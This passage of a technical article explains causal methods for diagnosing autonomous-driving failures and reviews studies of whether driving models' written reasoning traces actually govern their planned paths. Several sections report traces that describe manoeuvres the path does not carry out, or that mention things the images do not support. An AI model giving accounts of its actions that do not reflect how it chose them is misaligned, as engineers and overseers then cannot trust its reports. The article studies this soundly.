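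2. Choose a measure of danger. For slippery roads, they compare the braking and steering that the drive requires with what the road surface allows.
3. Draw the possible causes and effects, and state the situations the graph covers. Theirs excludes situations in which another vehicle affects what the car does.
4. Use the graph to find which variables to measure. The set must block every route by which a common cause could link the condition to the danger, and must not include any effects of the condition.
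5. Estimate the effect from data, and check whether the model fits.

Step 4 generalises the glare calculation. If *S* is a suitable set of variables, then

P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *s*) × P(*s*)

where the sum covers all values *s* of *S*. In the glare example, *S* is just the time of day. For slippery roads, the researchers' software found a set of nine variables, including tyre temperature, tyre pressure and speed. Two of the nine, the planned steering and planned acceleration, come from inside the planner, so an analyst without internal recordings could not use this set.

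The result can support a limit on the operational design domain. Koopmann and colleagues give the example of a car that must not drive when rainfall is at least 10 millimetres an hour and the temperature is at or below freezing. They argue that a rule aimed at a known cause is better than a general one such as "always keep five metres from other vehicles", which wouldn't stop a car from swerving on an empty icy road.

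The method assumes that the experts haven't overlooked an important common cause and that the graph contains no loops. The second assumption is hard to meet in traffic, where one car's braking affects another car, whose response then affects the first. A wrong graph can also fit the data in some respects. In one of the researchers' examples, an expert's model predicts exactly how often heavy rain occurs but gets its causes wrong, and comparing frequencies alone doesn't reveal the mistake.

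Engineers can instead learn the graph from data. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) explains the PC algorithm, one of the oldest methods. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line if the two variables are independent, either outright or once other variables are held fixed. In the glare data, glare and misses are related overall but unrelated within night scenes and within day scenes, so the algorithm deletes the line between them.

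Next, the algorithm looks for patterns that reveal the direction of the remaining lines, but here it finds none. "Night causes both glare and misses" and "glare causes night, which causes misses" imply the same independences, so the algorithm leaves the directions open. An engineer can rule out the second explanation because glare doesn't cause nightfall.

PC assumes that the data include every common cause. If the company hadn't recorded the time of day, the algorithm would have kept the line between glare and misses. It also assumes that no two effects cancel each other out exactly and that the samples are independent, which successive images from one drive are not. Even when these assumptions hold, the statistical tests can give wrong results, and *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that a single incorrect test can affect the whole graph. A related algorithm, FCI,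 allows for hidden common causes but often leaves more of the graph undecided.

Gansch and colleagues favour a compromise in which experts draw the graph and the probabilities come from data, because people's estimates of probabilities are prone to bias. They compare the approach with a fault tree, a standard safety diagram that traces a failure back to basic events and normally treats those events as independent. In their example, heavy traffic impairs one of a car's two sensors directly and the other by hiding objects from it. The fault tree leaves out this connection.

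They can use the causal graph to calculate the effect along each route separately. Heavy traffic multiplies the rate of missed objects by 8.1 through sensor 2 alone, but by only 1.2 through sensor 1 alone. An engineer would therefore work on sensor 2 first. These probabilities are also invented, and the researchers say the next step is validation on a real system.

### What-if tests in simulation

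Engineers can make a direct intervention by replaying the late stop in a simulator with a lighter coat on the pedestrian. They don't need a graph of the network's internals or any access to them. Waymo has used what-if tests for years. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company simulated what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over from the car. These simulations began with the real movements of everyone involved and usually covered only the next few seconds.

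*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) recommends restarting a failed run only shortly before the failure, at a distance set by the car's minimum reaction time. If the run restarts earlier, a changed planner might take the car somewhere else.

A causal graph still helps engineers decide what to keep fixed in a what-if test. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combines camera and radar estimates of the vehicle ahead. In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead of the car. The radar estimated the distance at 3.9 metres, but the camera reported low confidence that anything was there. Openpilot relied on the camera's output and didn't slow down.

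The researchers wanted to know whether the rule for combining the sensors had caused such crashes. They drew a graph of everything that could influence a collision. Random delays between the simulator and the driving software could also change the outcome when a crash was re-run, so they made the communication between the two programs deterministic. They then re-ran the crash, but shortly before it happened they switched to a rule that always picked the more accurate sensor. If the crash no longer occurred, they blamed the original rule. They found more than 150 errors of this kind. The replacement rule used the true positions of other vehicles, which a real car doesn't have, so the test identifies a cause but doesn't provide a usable fix.

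A crash can also have several sets of causes, and then the right explanation depends on what the engineer wants to do. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) simulated cars that a neural network steered between obstacles. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the collision on their own. Removing only obstacle 3 didn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough, but removing both 1 and 3 did prevent it. The researchers call {3, 5, 6} a sufficient explanation and {1, 3} a necessary one.

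Engineers who want more examples of a failure for testing need a sufficient explanation, because the failure should persist when everything else varies. To prevent the failure, they need a necessary explanation. In the dusk case, fading light and a dark coat might be sufficient to cause the late stop, but brighter street lamps would not prevent it if low sun and the same coat were also sufficient.

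Searching for these sets takes many runs, because 19 obstacles have more than half a million possible combinations. Yaacov and colleagues first tried 50 random removals to estimate which obstacles mattered most, and then removed obstacles in that order until the outcome changed. Across tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles, their method needed between 52 and 2,305 runs on average, compared with 159 to 3,169 for an exhaustive search that started with the smallest sets.

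The method assumes that removing one obstacle leaves the others where they are, which is true of traffic cones but not of moving cars. It also treats each obstacle as either present or absent. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to continuous changes, so that an engineer can consider how large a change was needed to avoid the failure.

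Every simulated what-if test depends on a repeatable simulator. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that runs in the widely used simulator CARLA varied significantly even from identical starting conditions. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially unstable. When runs vary, engineers have to run both versions many times and compare the failure rates, as with intermittent failures in replays. This measures the average effect of the change but doesn't show whether it would have prevented the failure under investigation.

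The simulator must also resemble the road closely enough. Koopmann and colleagues found no widely applicable measure of simulator validity with an agreed pass mark. They recommend first building and checking a causal model on real-world data, then using simulation to test remedies. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running the same test in several simulators and giving priority to results that match across them. This helps with errors peculiar to one simulator, but all the simulators may share other errors, such as showing a dark coat at dusk too clearly.

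### NVIDIA's scoring of explanation methods

In their June 2026 study, Priyadershi and colleagues used Pearl's hierarchy to judge which explanation methods can supply the evidence that safety standards require. They worked through ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS and derived 19 criteria for seven stages of a system's life. The four criteria for hazard identification, for example, are a directed chain from a condition to hazardous behaviour, a numerical measure of the effect's size, control for confounders, and a list of triggering conditions.

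They scored six methods and classified two of them as causal, structural causal models and causal tracing, which follows an effect through a system. The other four are SHAP, Grad-CAM, reasoning traces and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation gives an example of a changed input that would have changed the output.

The scores reflect only the type of output a method produces. A method gets 2 points if its output can in principle contain what the criterion requires, 1 if it can contain part of it, and 0 if it can't. On the directed chain criterion, a structural causal model gets 2 because its graph consists of arrows. A counterfactual explanation gets 1 because it shows one path at a time, and SHAP gets 0 because its output is a ranked list, which has no arrows.

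For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues then calculate a gap:

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / maximum score

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum score is 8. The structural causal model scores 8, and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3. The gap is (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that a stage requires a causal method if the gap is at least 30 per cent, as it is here.

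| Stage | Criteria | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% | Only causal methods qualify |
| Safety requirements | 2 | 0 | Tie |
| Data management | 3 | 50% | Only causal methods qualify |
| Model development | 1 | Below 0 | Reasoning traces score highest |
| Verification | 2 | 0 | Tie |
| Monitoring on the road | 3 | 0 | Causal models and reasoning traces tie |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% | Only causal methods qualify |

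Out of a maximum of 38 points across all 19 criteria, structural causal models score 35, causal tracing 25, counterfactual explanations 17, reasoning traces 15, SHAP 14 and Grad-CAM 7. Neither structural causal models nor causal tracing appeared at any stage in two surveys of explanation methods for automated driving. SHAP was the most common method in one of the surveys, which covered 84 papers. If the scoring is right, the literature has mostly neglected the methods that three of the seven stages require.

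### The pilot on 1,996 clips

The researchers then tried three of the methods on one vision-language-action model. They took 1,996 clips of real driving and added seven kinds of disturbance (brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a partly blocked sensor) to the images at several strengths. Including the undisturbed originals, this produced 79,840 rows of data, or 40 per clip. They measured how far each disturbance moved the planned path, and repeated the analysis on ten random divisions of the clips into training and test sets.

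The structural causal model was built using PC and another algorithm that learns graphs from data. The learned graphs had 6.7 arrows on average. Brightness, darkness and noise had a causal route to the change in path in all ten divisions, but fog, motion blur, rain and the blocked sensor did not appear in any of the graphs. A simple comparison of the path before and after each disturbance showed an effect for all seven disturbances.

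SHAP ranked the features in a separate statistical model that predicted how far the path would move. That model explained only about 12 per cent of the variation, so even a perfect explanation of it would have revealed little about the driving model. The researchers focused on silent failures, in which the end of the path moved by more than a metre while the reasoning trace stayed the same. SHAP ranked the active disturbance among the top five features in 52.9 per cent of the matched cases they examined.

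In one silent failure, meaning one that leaves the trace unchanged, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal when added brightness moved its path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The causal model was given the name of the disturbance by the experiment's labels, but the anomaly it detected was a symptom of the fault, later in the chain. Traces were more useful in the wider data, where some part of the trace changed in 48.4 per cent of the 19,461 disturbed runs with especially large changes of path.

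The researchers also tested whether a program could learn to identify the disturbance from its downstream effects, as an investigator must when no label is available. The program was right 30.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common disturbance (30.8 per cent).

### How well the argument holds up

Priyadershi and colleagues chose the criteria and awarded the scores themselves. They acknowledge this and plan to have outside raters score the methods without seeing the original results. So far, they have tested the three verdicts by changing one score at a time by one step, and none of the verdicts changed. This test is fairly weak because a different reading of the standards would change several scores at once. Incident investigation and data management would both fall below the 30 per cent threshold if the best non-causal method scored one step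 higher on two criteria. Hazard identification would need three such changes to fall below it.

The verdicts also depend on the assumption that the standards use "causal" in Pearl's sense. An engineer might reasonably read the same clauses as requiring a well-argued account of how a fault leads to a hazard, in which case a good fault tree or a careful written analysis could be enough. Several criteria go beyond the wording of the clauses. For example, the researchers interpret a clause about evaluating risk as requiring a numerical effect.

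Their classification of SHAP as a method of association, a limit they attribute to its mathematics, is also open to dispute. To compute a SHAP score, an engineer must decide what replaces a missing input, and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that one common choice amounts to an intervention. Suppose a model receives a rain signal and a wiper signal that always match, but uses only the rain signal. If the engineer replaces a missing signal with a value typical for the remaining one, the two signals share the credit equally, although the model ignores the wipers. If the engineer instead draws the replacement independently of the remaining signal, the rain signal gets all the credit. In Pearl's notation, this second method computes the effect of do(rain signal) on the model's output.

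This weakens the claim that SHAP can never answer a question about interventions. SHAP's output is still a list, however, so it isn't evidence for a chain of events. Janzing and colleagues also stress that the intervention concerns the model's inputs and not the outside world. For example, if engineers switch off a rain signal in the software, the road stays wet.

The pilot provides a stronger objection to the conclusion that engineers need a structural causal model. Its most successful method was the before-and-after comparison, which found all seven effects. Priyadershi and colleagues describe this method as correlational, but it was a controlled experiment, because they added the disturbances themselves to the same clips. By Pearl's definition, comparing a clip with and without added fog measures the effect of do(fog). Controlled experiments are not among the six methods they scored. The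 results support the case for causal evidence, but they don't show that it has to come from a learned graph.

They also show how an explanation can have the right type of output and the wrong content. A graph with no route from rain to the planned path still gets full marks for containing directed chains. An engineer who used it to compute the effect of do(rain) would get zero, and the company might leave rain out of its hazard analysis. Repeating the analysis did not expose the mistake, because rain, motion blur and the blocked sensor were missing in all ten divisions of the data. Relaxing the statistical threshold recovered fog but not the other three. The researchers attribute the omissions to a statistical test that is unreliable for small effects and for columns that are mostly zeros.

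Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that the right type of output is necessary but not enough, and that a correlational method can be useful for screening when the available causal model is poor. An engineer can also test a causal graph one arrow at a time. Suppose a graph of the late stop runs from fading light to low confidence scores, to a gap in the object list, and then to late braking. If the graph is right, raising the confidence scores to their daytime level while the scene stays dark should close the gap and remove the delay. If the car still brakes late, the light must also affect braking through a route missing from the graph.

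## Reasoning that the driving model writes itself

If a vision-language-action model had been driving during the late stop, its reasoning trace might have read "slow down for the pedestrian stepping off the kerb". An engineer could read that in seconds, without training a probe or drawing a causal graph. But the sentence explains why the car braked only if it influenced the decision to brake.

### How Alpamayo produces a trace and a path

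*Alpamayo-R1* generates the trace from the camera images and the car's recent motion, then generates the path from those inputs and the trace. If the images and motion are enough to choose a good path, training can produce a network that mostly ignores the trace, and its driving scores would not show this.

NVIDIA tried to link the text to the driving through its training data. In earlier datasets, many explanations were vague ("be cautious") or superficial ("sunny weather"), and some mentioned events that the car could not yet have seen. For Alpamayo's dataset, Chain of Causation, labellers find the moment of decision in a clip and use only evidence from before that moment. They choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, then write a sentence linking these to their causes. The list defines each decision, such as an "in-lane nudge", which is a temporary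 shift within the lane to leave more room around a hazard.

As with the annotated driving videos discussed earlier, the reasons in these labels are still inferred from a recording. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs with desired properties, and reports that this improved agreement between trace and path by 37 per cent. But a model can also receive that reward by describing a path it would have chosen anyway.

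In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 130 reasoning methods for driving models. They consider the main problem with reasoning in words to be its weak link to action, and they warn that a trace can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

### Right and wrong actions, right and wrong explanations

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) distinguishes four combinations of action and explanation. The table applies them to the pedestrian at dusk.

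| Action | Explanation | Example | What it means to an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The car brakes in time, and the trace mentions the pedestrian | The desired result, though the car may have braked for another reason |
| Right | Wrong | The car brakes in time, and the trace mentions a red light that isn't there | A passed test that needs investigating, because the next stop may not come in time |
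| Wrong | Right | The trace reads "stop for the pedestrian", but the path continues at full speed | The network had probably encoded the pedestrian, so the search starts with how it chose the path |
| Wrong | Wrong | The path continues at full speed, and the trace reads "the road ahead is clear" | The text gives no warning, and the search starts with detection |

Atakishiyev and colleagues regard the last combination as the worst. In one of their examples, a car drove through a red light, and the explanation was that the light had turned green. In another, a car turned right, but when they asked why it was turning left, the answer was that it was avoiding oncoming traffic. Both answers came from a separate model that answers questions about videos, so they show how a fluent explanation can be wrong, but not how often a driving model's own trace is wrong.

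In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 traces and their paths from Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of the model, using simulations rebuilt from real drives. Without looking at the path, they checked whether each trace described the scene accurately, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Fifty traces failed, 43 of them because they relied on something that the images did not support. For example, one trace recommended keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Of the 52 traces about following another vehicle, 40 passed, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

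Of the 100 traces that passed, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, and one person labelled most of them, so the proportions may not hold on ordinary roads. But the difference in safety is large enough that a mismatch is worth investigating.

### When a disturbance changes the trace

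In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether a change in the trace is a sign of an unreliable path. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, then repeated each scene under each of eight disturbances: four strengths of random noise, a darker image, a brighter image, light fog and heavy fog. They counted a trace as changed if even one word differed.

The trace changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 disturbed runs. The path deviated from the undisturbed one by 21.8 metres on average when the trace changed, and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

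The researchers calculated these figures by squaring the distance between the two paths at each of the 64 points, adding up the squares and taking the square root, so the figures are not average distances on the road. If every point is *d* metres off, the result is √64 × *d*, or 8*d*. Dividing by eight gives a typical distance of about 2.7 metres when the trace changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. The ratio is still 5.3, and a sideways shift of 2.7 metres would cover most of a lane's width.

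Across the eight conditions, the share of changed traces and the average deviation correlate at 0.99. For single runs, the correlation is only 0.53, so whether the trace changed accounts for about 28 per cent of the variation in deviation. The higher figure comes from averaging 1,996 scenes into one point per condition, which hides the differences between scenes. The lower figure is the relevant one for an engineer monitoring a car, who has to judge one scene at a time.

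Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested the changed trace as an alarm. They counted a deviation above 5 metres as unsafe, or about 0.6 metres per point by the same conversion.

| Disturbance | Large deviations detected | False alarms among the other runs | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 76.5% | 3.7% | 81.9% |
| Darker image | 63.5% | 12.8% | 84.2% |
| Strongest noise | 63.3% | 27.1% | 84.9% |
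| All eight | 64.7% | 10.2% | 83.2% |

The last column looks better than it would on the road, because about 44 per cent of the disturbed runs had large deviations. If only one plan in 100 had a large deviation, the same detection and false alarm rates would produce about 65 correct alarms and 1,010 false ones per 10,000 plans, so only 6 per cent of alarms would be correct.

A large deviation isn't necessarily a driving error either. Under the strongest noise, 70.6 per cent of paths crossed the threshold, but the average displacement error, measured against the path actually driven, rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. Some of the new paths were presumably as good as the old ones.

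The alarm also needs a clean copy of each disturbed image for comparison, which a car in real fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest comparing successive traces instead, since a trace that changes abruptly when the scene hasn't could indicate a degraded image. They have not yet tested this method.

Anyone repeating the experiment should also control the random numbers for the text and the path separately. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, but if the text and the path draw from the same stream, a longer or shorter trace changes the numbers left for the path. That could change the path regardless of what the words mean.

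In a second experiment, the researchers compared runs with and without a trace. The average displacement error was 11.8 per cent lower with a trace (2.06 metres instead of 2.33), and the benefit was largest for lane changes. The improvement may not come from the meaning of the text, because the researchers suppressed the trace by cutting the model's text allowance from 512 tokens (pieces of text) to one. This also removed the extra computation used to generate the text and gave the path network an unfamiliar input. The researchers point out that a stricter test would replace the trace with meaningless text of the same length.

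### Replacing the text

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) makes the most sweeping claim against reasoning traces. The team trained several models on about 50,000 driving examples, leaving out different information each time. A model given images, written reasoning and a text description of the car's motion and route scored 92.56 out of 100 over three seconds of driving. Without the reasoning, the score was 92.58, and without either reasoning or images it was 92.92. A model given images and reasoning but no description of motion and route scored 54.56.

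Song and colleagues concluded that reasoning and planning are decoupled. In their view, the text is a by-product of training, and the models plan mainly from the car's motion and route. In another test, they mirrored the car's recorded sideways motion. In every output they inspected, the text still gave reasons for the correct turn, but the planned path went the other way. They also replaced the decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score barely changed.

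The mirrored-motion test is good evidence about these particular models. The scores are weaker evidence that text can't matter. A model without images scored as well as any other, so reasoning about the road had little chance to improve the results. A path can also change without affecting its score.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured the movement of the path itself. The researchers, at the South Korean university KAIST, took four finished models, edited the text that each had produced and let it generate a new path from the same images. A path might move because the wording is unfamiliar, even if the meaning is the same, so they also gave each model a paraphrase and subtracted its effect:

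effect of an edit = movement after the edit − movement after a paraphrase

The table gives the average effects in metres for three of the models on the same 349 driving events. For comparison, the last row gives the movement when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Change | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.005 | 0.219 | 0.667 |
| Replace it with meaningless text of the same length | 0.098 | 0.027 | 0.440 |
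| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.475 | 0.070 | 0.112 |
| Rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left" | 0.639 | 0.483 | 0.261 |
| Negate the decision | 0.600 | 0.101 | 0.037 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 |

Changing the meaning of the reasoning text had the largest effect on Alpamayo-1.5, at 19.46 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. For AutoVLA, removing the text had more effect than changing its meaning. The fourth model, ORION, showed a similar pattern on another dataset, and telling it to do the opposite had no more effect than a paraphrase.

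For Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the text moved the path hardly more than rewording it did, while a false decision moved it by about 0.6 metres on average and about two metres at the end. The text can influence the path, but the model usually seems to choose much the same path without it. For R1, deleting the text had an effect of 0.219 metres, but replacing it with meaningless text of the same length had an effect of only 0.027 metres. Some of the 11.8 per cent improvement in *Lost in Fog* may therefore have come from having any text at all, though Manalu and colleagues measured how far the path moved, not whether it got worse.

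A small effect may make the car safer, because the edited sentence often contradicted the images. A car should not accelerate towards a visible pedestrian just because somebody changed its text to "the path ahead is clear". But a small effect also means that the sentence did not control the action. Blanking every camera is also such a drastic change that even a fairly important influence would seem small in comparison.

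The researchers then left the text alone and used image-editing software to remove the object that was the reason in the trace, such as a stopped truck. They excluded edits that left visible remnants of the object. When the models ran again, none of the new traces included the removed object as present or relevant, which is encouraging evidence that the text responds to the images. The paths did not always change to match the new traces. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's trace changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

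### Whether bends in the road hide small movements

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited traces with their paths. In scenes where the trace described a movement to the left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes. The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance, with matches in 71 of 155 scenes (46 per cent) for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1.

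This measure works for a turn at a junction but can fail for a nudge within a lane. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 71 metres in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans. On a bend of radius *R*, a car that stays in the middle of its lane ends up about *s*²/(2*R*) to one side of its original heading, where *s* is the distance travelled. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, that is five metres. A car that nudges half a metre to the right on a left-hand bend would still end up 4.5 metres to the left, and the comparison would count its trace as wrong. Even a bend with a radius of five kilometres, which looks straight to a driver, would cancel a half-metre nudge. A nudge is also temporary by definition, so the car may have returned to the middle of the lane by the end of the path.

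Bends should affect both groups of scenes about equally, so a real difference might still appear in the averages. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median endpoints of the "left" and "right" paths were only 0.01 metres apart, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA. If every Alpamayo-1.5 trace had described a half-metre nudge that lasted to the end of the path, the medians should have been about a metre apart. But if bends spread the endpoints with a standard deviation of five metres, the gap between two medians from groups of this size would have a standard error of about one metre. The result therefore can't rule out small nudges. But it makes it unlikely that most of the traces described turns or full lane changes that the car then carried out, because these would have left a gap of several metres.

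The models' texts may also have described different kinds of movement. On the dataset shared by all three, AutoVLA's text gave a direction in only 74 scenes, and its path matched that direction in 66 of them. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which could determine both the text and the path.

Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the path against the lane on a map. They asked four AI models to judge whether a path matched its trace. With only the raw positions, the judges' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, were between 0.56 and 0.62. Adding the car's position relative to the lane raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.82. Based on the study's human labels, agreement between path and trace was 74 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5, but this figure covers decisions about speed as well as steering and excludes the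 unreliable traces.

Bends therefore probably explain part of the 46 per cent, but they can't explain the case of the removed truck, where the road was the same in both runs. Researchers could settle the matter by repeating the KAIST comparison with positions measured from the centre of the lane and counting nudges, lane changes and turns separately.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful if, for example, generating the text gives the network useful extra computation that the words don't describe.

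One study used 200 scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning, checking whether driving and reasoning improved together. The later version often produced better paths even where a human judge found its reasoning no better, or worse. An engineer therefore can't assume that a release with better driving scores also has more reliable reasoning traces.

The researchers then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to find inconsistencies. They used a planner that divides its trace into a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre. Pinocchio makes five checks:

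- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the path also fits the justification

A trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. Gemini, Google's AI model, labelled the critic's training data. Its labels matched the majority view of human judges in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check. On new examples, Pinocchio's average accuracy across consistent and inconsistent cases was 87 per cent.

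Foutter and colleagues used Pinocchio's verdicts as a reward while training the planner. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4 per cent of its traces were fully consistent, compared with 43.4 per cent for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5 per cent for one trained with a more conventional reward for good reasoning. The planner trained with Pinocchio was slightly less accurate than the one rewarded only for its paths, with an average displacement error of 4.32 metres compared with 4.17.

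Gemini also graded the final results, so the planner may partly have learned to meet Gemini's particular standards. Nearly four in ten traces still failed at least one check.

In a further test, the researchers added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded consistently in 7.6 per cent of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three scenes) for Alpamayo 1.5. Both models failed in more than nine cases out of ten, which is a clearer result than the 1.6-fold improvement the paper reports.

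Even a trace that passes every check may be unfaithful. Foutter and colleagues show that a model that really chose its path through its stated reasoning would always pass perfect checks. A failed check can therefore expose an unfaithful trace. But suppose a network plans a stop for a pedestrian from the images and separately generates "pedestrian ahead, so stop". The description, justification, manoeuvre and path all agree, yet if an engineer changes the text to "keep speed", the car still stops. To find out whether a trace is faithful, an engineer has to change the text and see whether the path changes accordingly.

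The strictest definition requires the reasoning trace to contain everything the path depends on, which is too much for a short sentence. "Stop for the pedestrian", for example, doesn't give her position to the nearest half-metre, so the car needs the images for that. A more realistic aim is for the text to determine the manoeuvre and the images to determine the exact path.

### How a trace can warn of a fault without causing it

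The findings conflict less than they seem to. *Lost in Fog* changed the images and found that text and path tended to change together. The KAIST study changed only the text and found that the path moved much less than it did without the cameras. Both results would be expected if a degraded image affects the text and the path separately.

Suppose the camera image is degraded in 10 per cent of plans. When it is degraded, the trace and the path each have an 80 per cent chance of changing unexpectedly. When it is good, each has a 5 per cent chance. In both cases the two change independently, and the text has no influence on the path. Even so, the path changes in 53 per cent of the plans where the trace changes, and in only 7 per cent of the others. An unexpected change in the trace would therefore be a useful warning about the path, but rewriting the trace would never correct the path.

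The degraded image is a common cause, like night in the earlier example of glare and missed pedestrians. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link they found as correlational and suggest that text and path may share an earlier stage of processing.

Real models fall between this example and full dependence on the text. According to Yu and colleagues, *VLADriveBench*, which altered reasoning traces in a simulator, found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shapes its actions while ORION's does not. Manalu and colleagues found the same difference between the two models. Song and colleagues' claim that reasoning and planning are decoupled therefore fits ORION fairly well but is too strong for Alpamayo 1.5, whose path responds to a false decision in the text. An engineer has to test the model and version in use, because further training may change how much the text affects the model's actions.

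### What engineers can use traces for

**Finding recordings to examine.** A company can compare traces with paths across thousands of hours of driving and send the mismatches to an engineer. In the Yu study, seven of the nine unsafe paths with reliable traces didn't match those traces, nor did ten of the 15 unsafe paths in a separate set of hazardous scenes. False alarms were common and some unsafe paths matched their traces, so the comparison can help engineers decide which recordings to examine first but can't show that the rest are safe.

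An engineer can use a trace, like a heat map, to find a possible cause, such as a parked van, and then test it by removing the van from the images. The van may still need testing even if the trace doesn't mention it, because a single sentence leaves out most of the scene.

When the model plans a wrong path but its reasoning trace describes the scene accurately, the trace can help engineers narrow the search for the fault. Like a successful probe, it suggests that the network had the necessary information. But the model may mention a pedestrian because pedestrians are common at crossings, even if it didn't detect the one who is there.

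Traces alone can't show that a car braked for the right reason, so a verification engineer can't use them to rule out the white van on the test track. They are also a poor guide to which model drives best. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, ten of them built for driving, which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if they changed. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across the models, scores on these questions were not statistically linked to the accuracy of the planned paths.

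If the car in the late stop had run such a model, the recording might show that the trace first mentioned the woman 0.9 seconds after she became visible. To test whether the late mention caused the late braking, an engineer could insert "slow down for the pedestrian" into the trace at the moment she first appears and generate the path again. If the car still brakes late in the new path, the delay doesn't come from the text, and training the model to mention pedestrians sooner may improve the trace without making the car stop any earlier.

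## Showing that a correction has removed the fault

After a repair, a car may brake in time for reasons unrelated to the original fault. Engineers therefore have to check that the repair made the intended change inside the system and that this change improved the driving.

### From a proposed cause to a tested repair

Suppose engineers think the car braked late at dusk because its perception network had seen too few low-contrast pedestrians in training. They can test a repair in seven steps:

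1. Reproduce the failure on the software version that was driving, enough times to know how often it occurs.
2. Write down what the repair should change inside the system. Here, the network's confidence in the pedestrian should rise, and she should enter the object list within 0.3 seconds instead of 0.9. The planner's response to a listed pedestrian should stay the same.
3. Apply the repair without any other changes.
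4. Rerun the original scene, then variants with different clothing, light, walking speeds and directions.
5. Compare the old and new versions on a large collection of other scenes, including some in which the car should not brake.
6. Update the safety case. Claims about pedestrian detection need new evidence, and the engineers should also find out why the earlier tests missed the fault.
7. Release the repair to a few cars first, and count failures per encounter with a pedestrian at dusk.

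Engineers use the written prediction from step 2 to interpret the later results. If the woman enters the list sooner and the car brakes in time, the diagnosis was probably right. If the car brakes in time but she still enters the list 0.9 seconds late, the repair worked in some other way. For example, the network may have made the car more cautious in all dim scenes, and the delay could return on a brighter street where her coat matches the background. If she enters the list promptly but the car still brakes late, a second fault exists further along the chain.

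In step 5, engineers need to compare the versions scene by scene. Suppose the old version fails in 100 of 10,000 scenes and the new one fails in 80. The new version may have fixed 50 of the old failures and added 30, and the totals don't show whether the new failures are more dangerous.

### Repairs that fit only the known cases

A repaired system can pass a replay of every recorded failure and still have the underlying weakness. If all the recorded late stops happened between five and eight in the evening, a developer could lower the detection threshold during those hours. The car would then pass every replay, but it could still miss a pedestrian in deep shade at noon.

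One safeguard is to hide some of the failures from the people who design the repair. With 12 recorded failures, the designers might work on eight and then test the repair on the other four. A repair that works in only half of such cases would still pass all four tests one time in 16, so the engineers also need to test it in varied scenes.

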